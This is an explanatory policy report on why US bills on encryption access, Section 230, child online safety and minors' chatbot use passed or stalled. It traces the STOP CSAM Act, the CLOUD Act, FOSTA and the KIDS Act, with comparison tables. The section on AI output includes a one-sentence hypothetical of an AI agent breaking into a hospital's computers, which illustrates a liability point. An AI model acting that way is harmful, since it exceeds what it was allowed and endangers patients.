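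A similar bill on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the STOP CSAM Act, is closer to passing. It would let victims sue a service that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosts such material, for at least $300,000 in the version now before Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in 2023 and again in June 2025. The Senate then left it on the calendar for a year, until its sponsors, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Dick Durbin of Illinois, sought to add it to the annual defense bill. Hawley's office announced in July that it was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate version of the defense bill (*Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

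Under the current text, a court cannot hold a company liable solely for using end-to-end encryption or lacking a key. A plaintiff could still use those facts as evidence of intent, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). A company could also defend itself by proving it could not remove the material without compromising encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks this is too weak. Writing about the 2025 version, EFF (2025) argues that a company can use the defense only after being sued, and that small services may scan messages or give up encryption to avoid the legal expense.

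The House's defense bill does not include the STOP CSAM Act, and as of December 5, 2026, negotiators had not published a final text. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) expected a vote in the week of December 7. If the act becomes law as part of the defense bill, Congress will have changed companies' incentives to use encryption without deciding whether police are entitled to access encrypted messages.

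### Why a stalemate favors encryption

Each side has been able to block the other's bills. The FBI's allies kept the SAFE Act off the House floor. Wyden threatened to filibuster the Burr-Feinstein draft, so its supporters would have needed 60 votes, and the White House would not help them. The EARN IT Act had unanimous committee support, but Senate leaders would have had to give days of floor time to a bill that large technology companies and civil liberties groups both opposed.

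The stalemate favored companies, which need no permission to add encryption to products sold in the United States and so could go ahead whenever Congress did nothing. WhatsApp finished encrypting messages for more than a billion users in 2016, and Facebook Messenger began doing so by default in 2023. An access law would now have to change services that people already use, much as a federal privacy law would have to take away California's deletion tool. Even the threat of a law can speed the spread of encryption. In 1991 Senator Joe Biden added language to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain readable messages. The language never became law, but it prompted the programmer Philip Zimmermann to release PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread around the world.

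The companies therefore needed a statute less than the police did. After 1999 they could sell strong encryption at home and abroad, though a later Congress could still restrict it. Goodlatte, who has since left the House, was still asking for legislation in October 2026, in *Only Congress can defend our right to private conversation*.

It is hard to measure how much the stalemate has hindered investigators. The Congressional Research Service reports that federal and state judges authorized 2,101 wiretaps in 2023. Police encountered encryption in 472 of them and could not decrypt it in 425, about a fifth of all wiretaps authorized. That figure leaves out locked phones and any wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful. The FBI admitted in 2018 that it had seriously overstated its count of locked phones, and as of July 2024 it had not published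 the corrected figure it promised, according to Techdirt.

### A bill that companies and prosecutors both wanted

The CLOUD Act of 2018 dealt with data stored abroad, a different obstacle to investigators than encryption. In 2013 prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not cover such data, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018.

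Prosecutors and companies both had reasons to prefer a law to a court ruling. Prosecutors might have lost, and a loss would have denied them a great deal of evidence. Companies risked being ordered to hand over data that another country's law forbade them to release. The CLOUD Act requires providers to produce data they control wherever they store it, but lets them challenge some orders that conflict with foreign law. It also allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign police request data directly from American companies. Microsoft, Apple, Google, Facebook and the Justice Department all endorsed the bill.

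Congressional leaders put the CLOUD Act into a spending bill of more than 2,200 pages, which became law in March 2018, less than two months after the act was introduced. No committee had held a markup. Civil liberties groups objected to the act's contents and the process, but they could not stop it without technology companies on their side. The sponsors also avoided the encryption dispute. Under the act, an agreement with a foreign country cannot require companies to be able to decrypt data.

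A must-pass bill might have carried an encryption mandate, as one did the CLOUD Act, but the mandate's opponents would have had much more reason to fight the package. The main difference is that companies and prosecutors could both gain from the CLOUD Act. The encryption dispute leaves little room for a trade because a company either can read a message or cannot.

### Were the experts or the agencies decisive?

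Access mandates may have failed partly because security experts have almost unanimously opposed them. In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers and other specialists, including inventors of modern cryptography, urged the White House to drop Clipper. A 1996 National Research Council report, which Congress had ordered, recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the country. Jim Dempsey, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jarvis and Martin that a 1997 technical report on the risks of key escrow "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing."

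Law enforcement officials reply that experts hold access to encrypted data to a standard that no product meets. Attorney General William Barr argued in 2019 that all systems carry some risk, and that society should accept slightly more if it helps solve serious crimes. Many email and cloud companies already keep keys to their users' data and comply with court orders. Barr was right that experts cannot settle how much risk is worth taking, but experts dispute that the increase would be small, since one flaw in a popular service could expose a billion people.

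Expert opinion cannot explain why the SAFE Act failed, since most experts wanted stronger encryption. Expert opinion also seems to have influenced Congress less than money did. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved and concluded that key escrow failed mainly because companies said it would make them lose foreign customers. The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and many had a reputation to defend. But Stewart Baker, who had argued for Clipper as the National Security Agency's top lawyer, said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins" and agreed that privacy groups and academics might not have won alone.

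Another explanation is that the government is divided. Investigators want to read messages, while other officials have to protect government networks and American businesses from spies. After the 2024 phone company hacks, the federal cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The division extends to Congress. In May 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees objected to a Canadian police access bill because it could harm Americans' privacy, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House GOP warns Canada its new cybersecurity bill could pose privacy risks* (2026).

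The FBI sees no contradiction. It says it supports strong encryption and wants companies to manage it so that they can still obey a warrant. This position is consistent only if companies can build such a system safely, so the argument again depends on the experts' judgment. Disagreement among agencies probably mattered in 2016, when Obama would not back the Burr-Feinstein draft. It explains less about 2020, when the attorney general and the Senate Judiciary chairman both wanted access and still could not get a mandate through committee. Company opposition fits more of the cases, including CALEA, which passed once it left encryption alone and offered phone companies money.

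### Answers to the seven questions

CALEA, like the CLOUD Act, covered a narrow subject, reflected a deal between investigators and their critics, and set terms that companies could accept. But it passed without being attached to a must-pass bill, as the CLOUD Act was.

| Question | SAFE Act (1997–99) | Burr-Feinstein draft (2016) | EARN IT Act (2020–23) | STOP CSAM Act (2025–26) | CLOUD Act (2018, passed) |
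|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Encryption sales and exports | Readable data from almost any communications or storage company | One harm, with indirect effects on encryption | One harm, with indirect effects on encryption | Access to data stored abroad |
| Do both parties want the same change? | Many members did, but both parties split | No, both parties split | Yes in the Senate committee | Yes in the Senate committee | Largely |
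| Are state law and enforcement settled? | Not the main dispute | Not the main dispute | No: critics feared suits under varied state laws | No: critics object to suits based on recklessness | Largely |
| Industry position | In favor | Against | Largely against | Largely against | Large technology companies in favor |
| Leadership | White House and House Rules chair against | Senate Intelligence leaders for; president declined to back it | Senate Judiciary leaders for; no floor vote | Senate Judiciary leaders for; absent from the House defense bill | Justice Department and congressional leaders for |
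| Vehicle or deadline | None | None | None | Defense bill; final text unpublished on December 5, 2026 | Spending bill; Supreme Court ruling expected by summer |
| Triggering event | None | San Bernardino attack | No single event | No single event | Microsoft's court case |

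## Why has Section 230 barely changed?

The EARN IT and STOP CSAM bills would both pressure companies by withdrawing part of their Section 230 protection. Section 230 has critics in both parties. President Donald Trump called for its repeal, and so did Joe Biden (Reason, 2021). Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to change it, but only one substantial amendment has passed, a 2018 law on sex trafficking.

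### What the law protects

Suppose a customer posts a review falsely claiming that a café poisoned her. The café can sue the customer but generally not the review site, because Section 230 bars courts from treating a site as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If the site deletes the review, a second provision protects it from a suit by the customer, as long as it acted in good faith. The site may remove even lawful material that it considers "otherwise objectionable."

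ITIF's *Overview of Section 230* (2021) lists federal criminal law, copyright law and sex-trafficking law among the exceptions to this protection. A site is also responsible for anything it writes or helps to develop. But in 1997 a federal appeals court held that a site keeps its protection even after someone tells it that a post is false.

If Section 230 were repealed, the First Amendment would still protect many of websites' decisions about whose speech to carry, though the Congressional Research Service thinks this protection is probably narrower than Section 230's. A First Amendment defense can also take longer to establish in court, whereas Section 230 has let judges dismiss many cases at the start. The federal appeals court for the western states weakened this advantage in August 2026 by ruling that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued, according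 to Techdirt's *section 230*. Some plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of what users post on it.

### An amendment to an indecency law

Section 230 began as a response to a 1995 court ruling. An anonymous user on a message board run by Prodigy, an early online service, had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A New York court held that Prodigy was legally the publisher of the accusation because it screened messages with software and had "Board Leaders" who removed posts that broke its rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Four years earlier, another court had ruled in favor of CompuServe, a rival that did not review what it carried. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not trying to remove harmful material.

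Meanwhile, Senator James Exon of Nebraska promoted the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to show minors indecent material online. Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and later a senator, preferred to encourage companies to filter such material themselves. Cox recalls in *Section 230* that they first wrote their measure as a separate bill opposing Exon's. The House added it to a telecommunications bill by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995. The Senate had already added Exon's measure to its own version, and negotiators kept both measures, which became law in February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act, a long-awaited rewrite of the rules for phone and cable companies.

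In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the criminal indecency rules that Congress had passed alongside Section 230, because they would have suppressed too much lawful speech among adults. Nobody had challenged Section 230, so it stayed in force. Online companies kept the protection that Cox and Wyden had wanted for them and escaped the indecency rules.

### The same target for opposite reasons

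*What Has Congress Been Doing on Section 230?* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2025) reports that Democrats have tended to blame Section 230 for letting harmful content spread, while Republicans have said it protects companies that censor conservatives. Both parties want to weaken the law, but their bills would push companies in opposite directions.

Two bills show the conflict. The Stop the Censorship Act, which Republican Paul Gosar of Arizona reintroduced in February 2025, would protect a platform's decision to remove material only if the material was unlawful. The Health Misinformation Act, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced in 2021, would have withdrawn protection from platforms whose algorithms promoted health misinformation during a public health emergency. If someone posted a false but lawful claim about a vaccine, the platform would face more legal risk for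 removing it under Gosar's bill and for recommending it under Klobuchar's.

Neither bill would necessarily achieve its sponsor's aim, because a person suing a platform would still need a valid legal claim, and most false statements about health are not illegal. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that defends Section 230, points out in *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* that the Supreme Court has also treated a platform's choices about its feed as protected expression. A platform could therefore often win under the First Amendment, though perhaps after a longer and costlier case.

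Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* lists 83 proposals through early October 2025, with 18 from 2020, 27 from each of the next two Congresses, and 11 from the current one. The total includes reintroduced bills, separate House and Senate versions, and some measures that affect Section 230 only indirectly. Only two of the proposals became law, and neither changed the text of Section 230. One is a 2022 measure that lets federal judges have their personal details removed from the internet, and the other is the 2025 Take It Down Act on intimate images.

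Even a president's support and a must-pass bill did not overcome the disagreement. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode the veto, its only override of Trump's first term. That same month Trump wanted Congress to raise pandemic relief payments from $600 to $2,000. Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell put the larger payments into a bill that also repealed Section 230. Democrats would not accept the bill, and neither the payments nor the repeal passed.

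The parties' different complaints do not explain every failure. In 2020, Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Republican John Thune of South Dakota introduced a more modest bill that would have made platforms publish their rules, handle complaints and remove material that a court had found illegal. They revised it in 2021, and Schatz introduced it again in 2023, but the Senate Commerce Committee never sent it to the floor. The bill offered something to both parties, but not what either most wanted.

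### Repeal as a way to force a deal

Some members of Congress now want to repeal Section 230 first and negotiate a replacement afterward. In December 2025 Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would end the law two years after enactment. If Congress then did nothing, companies would lose the protection that inaction currently preserves. McMorris Rodgers and Pallone, who had worked together on the 2022 privacy bill, proposed a similar deadline in 2024.

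The Graham-Durbin bill to sunset Section 230 has five sponsors from each party, but they disagree about what should follow. In Durbin's press release, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complains that companies "censor conservative voices," while Peter Welch of Vermont wants to protect people from misinformation. Both can support a deadline because each can hope to win the negotiation over a replacement. Critics doubt that Congress would agree on one in time. Experts cited by The Washington Times (2026) warn that changes to the law could lead companies either to remove far more content or to stop moderating altogether.

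All ten sponsors of the Sunset Section 230 Act sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Commerce Committee, and a July 2026 copy of PolicySoup's page on it still listed it there. A House bill from Republican Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, who wants platforms to leave more lawful speech up, would repeal Section 230 at the end of December 2026. It also went to committee, California Insider reported. Both bills will lapse on January 3, and Durbin, one of the Senate sponsors, is retiring.

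Durbin renewed the call for repeal in March 2026, after juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection law, as MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reported. The verdicts gave the campaign publicity but somewhat weakened its argument that victims cannot win in court while Section 230 remains.

### Backpage and the 2018 amendment

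The one substantial amendment to Section 230 grew out of a dispute over Backpage, a classified ads website that was the largest online market for commercial sex in the country. Some of the ads offered children. Three young women who said traffickers had sold them through the site as minors sued Backpage, but in March 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their claims. The judges said that if the law went too far, it should be fixed through legislation.

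A Senate subcommittee led by Republican Rob Portman of Ohio and Democrat Claire McCaskill of Missouri was already investigating Backpage. When the company defied a subpoena for documents, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce it in court. The investigators reported in January 2017 that Backpage's software had deleted words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from ads before publishing them. The ads still ran, but without the words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. This damaged the company's claim that it only hosted other people's ads. As Cox (2020) explains, Section 230 does not protect a platform that is complicit in developing illegal content.

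In August 2017 Portman introduced a bill to let victims and states take such websites to court. The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and Amazon, opposed it because members feared lawsuits over posts they knew nothing about. Other technology companies, including Oracle, supported it. In November the sponsors narrowed the bill so that a company would be liable only if it knowingly assisted trafficking, and the association endorsed it. That week, lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter had faced hostile questions in Congress about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The narrower wording gave the companies a reason to accept the bill, and they were also poorly placed to keep fighting a measure against child trafficking.

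The House folded Portman's bill into its own, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), and passed it in February 2018 by 388 votes to 25. The Senate passed it in March by 97 to 2. Wyden cast one of the two votes against it. In a floor speech quoted in Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230* (2021), he predicted that the bill would be "ineffective" and have "harmful unintended consequences."

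FOSTA removed Section 230 as a defense to certain state prosecutions and federal civil suits over sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties if the operator recklessly disregarded trafficking. The new crime covers prostitution between consenting adults, so the law went beyond sex trafficking, the harm that had united Congress.

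Prosecutors hardly used FOSTA's new criminal provision in its first three years. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, counts only one prosecution under it, from June 2020. By the time of the report, the government had not sought restitution for victims under the provision and courts had not awarded damages. Prosecutors already had other laws to use. The report counts at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled platforms in the online commercial sex market, and federal agents seized Backpage five days before Trump signed FOSTA. Civil suits also proved difficult. In 2022 an appeals court required plaintiffs to show that a website's own conduct violated the federal trafficking law.

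The law had more effect on companies' behavior. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that FOSTA's legal effects "have been far outstripped by its policy outcomes." Two days after the Senate vote, the classifieds site Craigslist closed its personal ads and blamed the bill. Sex workers reported losing websites they had used to find clients and screen them for danger. Advocacy groups wrote to Biden in 2021 that the law had also made trafficking victims harder to find, according to the Daily Dot. Backpage was seized in the same month that FOSTA was enacted, so it is difficult to say how much of this harm the law caused. GAO found that the two events together led many operators to move their platforms overseas and scattered buyers and sellers across other sites.

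FOSTA remains a model for supporters of new exceptions and a warning for opponents. The STOP CSAM Act takes the same approach to child sexual abuse material. If it survives in the final defense bill, it will be the first comparable cut to Section 230's protection since 2018. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that its sponsors, Hawley and Durbin, introduced another bill in November to keep companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. Without that second bill, companies could still keep victims out of court even if the STOP CSAM Act gave them a right to sue.

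### Does Section 230 cover AI output?

In June 2023 Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection in cases involving "the use or provision" of generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other media. Companies would have kept their protection for removing objectionable material. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting. The committee never voted on the bill, which lapsed at the end of that Congress.

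Section 230 may never have protected chatbot makers. It covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the information. If a chatbot invents an accusation of embezzlement, no other person wrote it. Cox and Wyden have said their law does not cover such output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, though the court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

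It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's maker when someone else supplied part of the content. If the chatbot accurately summarizes a news article that contains a false accusation, its maker could argue that the information came from the newspaper, much as it does when a search engine shows an excerpt. If a user asks for a false story about a neighbor, the company's model writes the sentences based on the user's idea. Courts would have to decide whether the company contributed enough to lose protection.

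The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have settled these cases against the company, but its wording was broad. A social network might have lost protection when a user posted a libelous image made with another company's AI tool, even though the network had only hosted it. For falsehoods that chatbots generate themselves, the bill might have done little more than confirm existing law.

Section 230 matters even less for some of the harms that worry critics of frontier AI. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital would sue over the break-in, and the developer could hardly argue that it had only published someone else's information.

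### Answers to the seven questions

FOSTA passed as a separate bill, without a deadline or a must-pass bill to carry it.

| Question | Gosar and Klobuchar bills (2021–25) | Sunset Section 230 Act (2025–26) | Hawley-Blumenthal AI bill (2023) | FOSTA (2018, passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Removal of lawful posts; promotion of health misinformation | All of Section 230 | Any claim involving generative AI | Sex trafficking, though the text also covers prostitution |
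| Do both parties want the same change? | No, the bills conflict | They share a deadline but not a replacement | The two sponsors did; never tested in a vote | Yes |
| Are state law and enforcement settled? | No | No: repeal would expose companies to suits under varied state laws | No: it would have allowed federal and state claims | Largely, after the sponsors narrowed the bill |
| Industry position | Largely against | Largely against | Largely against | Divided at first; main internet trade group in favor after changes |
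| Leadership | No committee action | Senate Judiciary leaders for; no Commerce Committee vote | Top Commerce Republican objected | Leaders of both chambers and the president for |
| Vehicle or deadline | None | None | None | None |
| Triggering event | The pandemic, for Klobuchar's bill | No single event | Release of ChatGPT and similar tools | Backpage court ruling and Senate investigation |

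## Why have popular online child-safety bills stalled?

FOSTA became law after both chambers voted for the same text. Bills to protect children from social media have been about as popular as FOSTA. The best known, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not pass it. When the House was about to pass a bill containing a section of the same name in 2026, senators who had campaigned for KOSA tried to stop the House bill.

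### From the Facebook leak to the 2024 vote

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide said that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led five hearings on social media and children and introduced KOSA in February 2022, according to Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026).

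KOSA's main provision was a duty of care covering harms to minors such as eating disorders. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in 2022 and again in July 2023, when some members said it still needed work to address LGBTQ+ groups' concerns, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce Committee advances KOSA and COPPA* (2023). Those groups feared that conservative state attorneys general would treat material about being gay or transgender as a danger to children. In February 2024 the sponsors changed the bill so that only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, and several of the groups dropped their opposition. Microsoft, Snap and X supported the bill, while trade groups representing Meta and Google opposed it.

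Only Ron Wyden and two Republicans, Mike Lee and Rand Paul, voted against KOSA that July. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version with a narrower duty of care in September. Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders worried that federal regulators would use the duty to suppress conservative speech. The LGBTQ+ groups had also feared that officials would abuse the duty, but the Republican leaders expected the abuse to come from Democratic officials. Blackburn and Blumenthal negotiated new wording with X in December, but Johnson still had reservations, and the House never voted on the bill.

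### The KIDS Act

House Republicans started again with a larger package in March 2026, when the Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote. The package included a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Committee Democrats' main objection was that it would override too many state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

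Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the committee's top Republican and top Democrat, announced a compromise on June 22. It made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. It also added a registry of data brokers and a version of COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 children's privacy law. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, suggests that Guthrie may have wanted Democratic votes as insurance, since Republicans had a very thin majority and technology companies might lobby against the bill.

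The sponsors released a further revision on Friday, June 26, and the House passed it the following Monday by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Leaders used suspension of the rules, so the bill needed 256 votes, two-thirds of those cast. Another 17 no votes would have defeated it, and 51 seats were vacant or belonged to members who did not vote. Suspension also bars floor amendments, so supporters of the duty of care could not force a vote on restoring it.

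### "Reasonable policies" and "reasonable care"

The House bill would require platforms to adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling, and financial harm from deceptive practices. The Senate bill would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to prevent or reduce harm whenever they create or introduce a design feature. Its list of harms adds eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety related to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

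Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos, and an app's recommendation system offers her more extreme ones until she stops eating. Under the Senate bill, the FTC could challenge the company for designing that system carelessly. The House bill would not require the company to have a policy on eating disorders. It would regulate design to some extent, because the company would have to let her turn off personalized recommendations and limit features that encourage compulsive use. But the company could meet that requirement by offering the controls, even if its recommendations were harmful.

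Both bills cover drug sales but would work differently. If dealers used an app's disappearing messages to sell pills to teenagers, a regulator applying the House bill would mostly examine whether the company had a reasonable policy against dealing and enforced it. Under the Senate bill, the regulator could also examine the company's decision to make messages disappear.

The Senate bill also covers more services, including video games, messaging apps and video streaming. The House's KOSA section mainly covers social media, though another part of the KIDS Act deals with games. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more familiar with the House standard and that the duty of care is less tested (*Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). NetChoice, a trade group, called the House bill "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's, but said it too would violate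 the First Amendment.

### Why some senators preferred no bill

Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Senate Commerce, argued that the House bill would help social media companies get lawsuits thrown out, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. If she was right, the bill would leave families worse off than having no federal law. A company sued over an addictive feed could argue that Congress had considered the problem and required only reasonable policies, and that it had such policies. It might also argue that a stricter duty under state law conflicted with the federal one.

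The compromise text makes Cantwell's prediction less likely to come true. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the text overrides only conflicting state laws and expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law. A company could still cite its compliance as evidence that it had behaved reasonably, but that would protect it less than having the case dismissed. Cantwell's objection applied better to the March text. That month, *OPPOSE H.R. 7757* (2026), a paper from the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' lobby, argued that the bill would gut stronger state policies and let technology companies define their own duties.

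Senators also had a tactical reason to oppose a weaker bill. Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it, so passing the House text could have ended their chance to enact a duty of care. Blumenthal worried that lobbyists would exploit confusion between the two versions of KOSA. He called the House bill "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Some outside groups agreed, including Issue One, which had worked for earlier versions but called this one "gutted" in *Vote Recommendation Vote No on the KIDS Act*.

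Other child-safety advocates supported the compromise, and fifteen children's and medical groups wrote to the House committee's leaders in favor of it. Pallone replied to critics that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling," and that states could pass stronger laws, including a duty of care. This did not satisfy Blackburn, who wanted a duty of care in federal law.

### Free speech and age checks

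Opponents of a duty of care argue that it would make platforms remove lawful speech. No company can reliably predict which posts will make a teenager depressed, so a cautious one might hide anything on the subject, including advice from people who have recovered. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the Senate bill lets the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objects to the House bill, arguing that officials may pursue people who use a website to cause harm but may not redesign the website.

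Blackburn and Blumenthal reply that their bill regulates design. When they reintroduced it in May 2025, they said it would not let officials sue over content or speech. The House sponsors included a ban on enforcement based on viewpoint. Bernard notes that minors could still search for content themselves.

Whether these replies succeed will probably depend on which feature is regulated. A limit on autoplay applies to every video regardless of content, and courts have found that some design rules do not restrict speech. But a demand that a feed show fewer dieting videos depends on their content, and courts usually apply a much tougher test to content-based laws. The Senate's list of harms could lead regulators to make such demands.

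Both bills state that they do not require platforms to verify ages. But the House's KOSA section applies when a platform knows "or should have known" that a user is a minor. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent person would have learned, so a platform that never checked could be liable. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation predicts that companies will ask users for driver's licenses, passports or facial scans. Adults would then have to prove their age too, and some could no longer use a site anonymously.

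The House sponsors tried to prevent this with a clause saying the bill does not require companies to collect more information about age than they already do in the normal course of business. A social network that already estimates ages to target ads could probably use those estimates. A small forum that knows only its users' email addresses would have less evidence of their ages, and might apply its protections to everyone or start checking IDs.

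The sponsors had made the age-check problem worse to satisfy other critics. The March text covered only platforms that actually knew a user was a minor or willfully ignored the signs. Safety advocates and state attorneys general thought companies could evade this standard too easily. Guthrie and Pallone therefore strengthened it for KOSA and some other parts of the bill, which gave companies more reason to find out how old their users were.

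### The bills on children and chatbots

The KIDS Act also includes the SAFE BOTs Act, which covers minors' use of AI chatbots. A chatbot would have to tell a minor that it is not a person at the start of a session and when asked. It could not claim to be a licensed professional, and it would have to provide crisis hotline information. After three hours, it would have to suggest a break. Issue One complains that this last rule is weaker than limits some social media companies have adopted voluntarily. Another part of the package would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

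The Senate Commerce Committee took a different approach on August 5, when it approved three bills on children and AI alongside its version of KOSA. The CHATBOT Act, from committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would require a parent's consent for a teenager to open an account and let parents oversee a child's use through a family account. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor had a family account, notify the parents. Cruz sponsored these new obligations for AI companies after blocking the 2023 bill that would have denied them Section 230 protection.

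The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Democrat Ed Markey, would ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit how long chatbots could remember what minors told them. The committee set a default limit of 30 days, which parents could extend, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). Cruz argued that a longer memory helps with tasks such as learning a language, while Markey warned of a permanent record of children's disclosures. The third bill would order a study of AI toys.

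The two chambers' chatbot proposals could be combined fairly easily. Both include referrals to crisis services, and Congress could require the House's disclosures as well as the Senate's family accounts. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed both the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Attaching the chatbot proposals to KOSA would also make their passage depend on the dispute over KOSA's duty of care.

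### Each chamber with its own text

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and the three AI bills by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. A voice vote leaves no tally and can hide doubts, though news reports called the approval unanimous. Senator Edward Markey said the same day that he still worried officials could use KOSA against LGBTQ+ young people (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). The committee split 15 to 13 along party lines on a fifth bill, which would make pornography sites verify ages, and needed a new vote because too few senators had attended in person. The House had passed a version of that bill as part of the KIDS Act.

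Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House's KOSA, which she called "toothless." The chambers planned to negotiate in the fall, Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. But on September 1, a House subcommittee approved another bill, which would require platforms to get parental consent before processing data about users under 16. Pallone said it contradicted the KIDS Act, which the Senate still had not taken up, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). Guthrie's committee was now considering the bill, which could unsettle his compromise with Pallone.

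The White House further complicated matters by trying to trade child-safety legislation for preemption of state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) lists KOSA, federal age verification and a bill on digital copies of people's voices and faces among the measures on offer. Blackburn worked with the White House on such a package, while Blumenthal warned against an alliance between the administration and technology companies. The offer gave the president a reason to support KOSA, but it tied the bill to the kind of dispute over state law that has blocked federal privacy bills.

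The disagreement between the chambers does not follow party lines, so the change of majority in January may not end it. Pallone, who negotiated the House text, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, while Cantwell, who tried to stop that text, could regain the chair of Senate Commerce. Any version still pending on January 3 will lapse.

The 91 to 3 vote showed that senators would accept the Senate's text, but not what they would give up to get a law or what the House would accept. COPPA 2.0 is an even clearer case. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in March 2026, and the House passed its own version inside the KIDS Act less than four months later, but the chambers still had to agree on which companies should be treated as knowing a user's age. Support for the same wording from the leaders of both responsible committees would be a better sign of progress, though even that was not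 enough for the 2024 privacy bill, which House majority leaders opposed.

### Answers to the seven questions

The child-safety bills had a more widely shared diagnosis of the problem and stronger triggering events than the general privacy bills, but they lacked a text that both chambers would accept.

| Question | KOSA (2022–24) | KIDS Act (2026) | Senate KOSA (2026) | Senate chatbot bills (2026) |
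|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Platform design and many harms to minors | Broad package on platforms, games, chatbots and data | Platform design and many harms to minors | Minors' chatbot accounts, advertising and data |
| Do both parties want the same change? | Yes in the Senate; House Republicans divided | House committee leaders did after the compromise | Yes in the Senate committee, with some doubts | Largely in the Senate committee |
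| Are state law and enforcement settled? | No: critics feared political enforcement | Settled in the House with a floor; senators feared harm to lawsuits | No: the chambers disagree over the duty of care | Not yet negotiated between the chambers |
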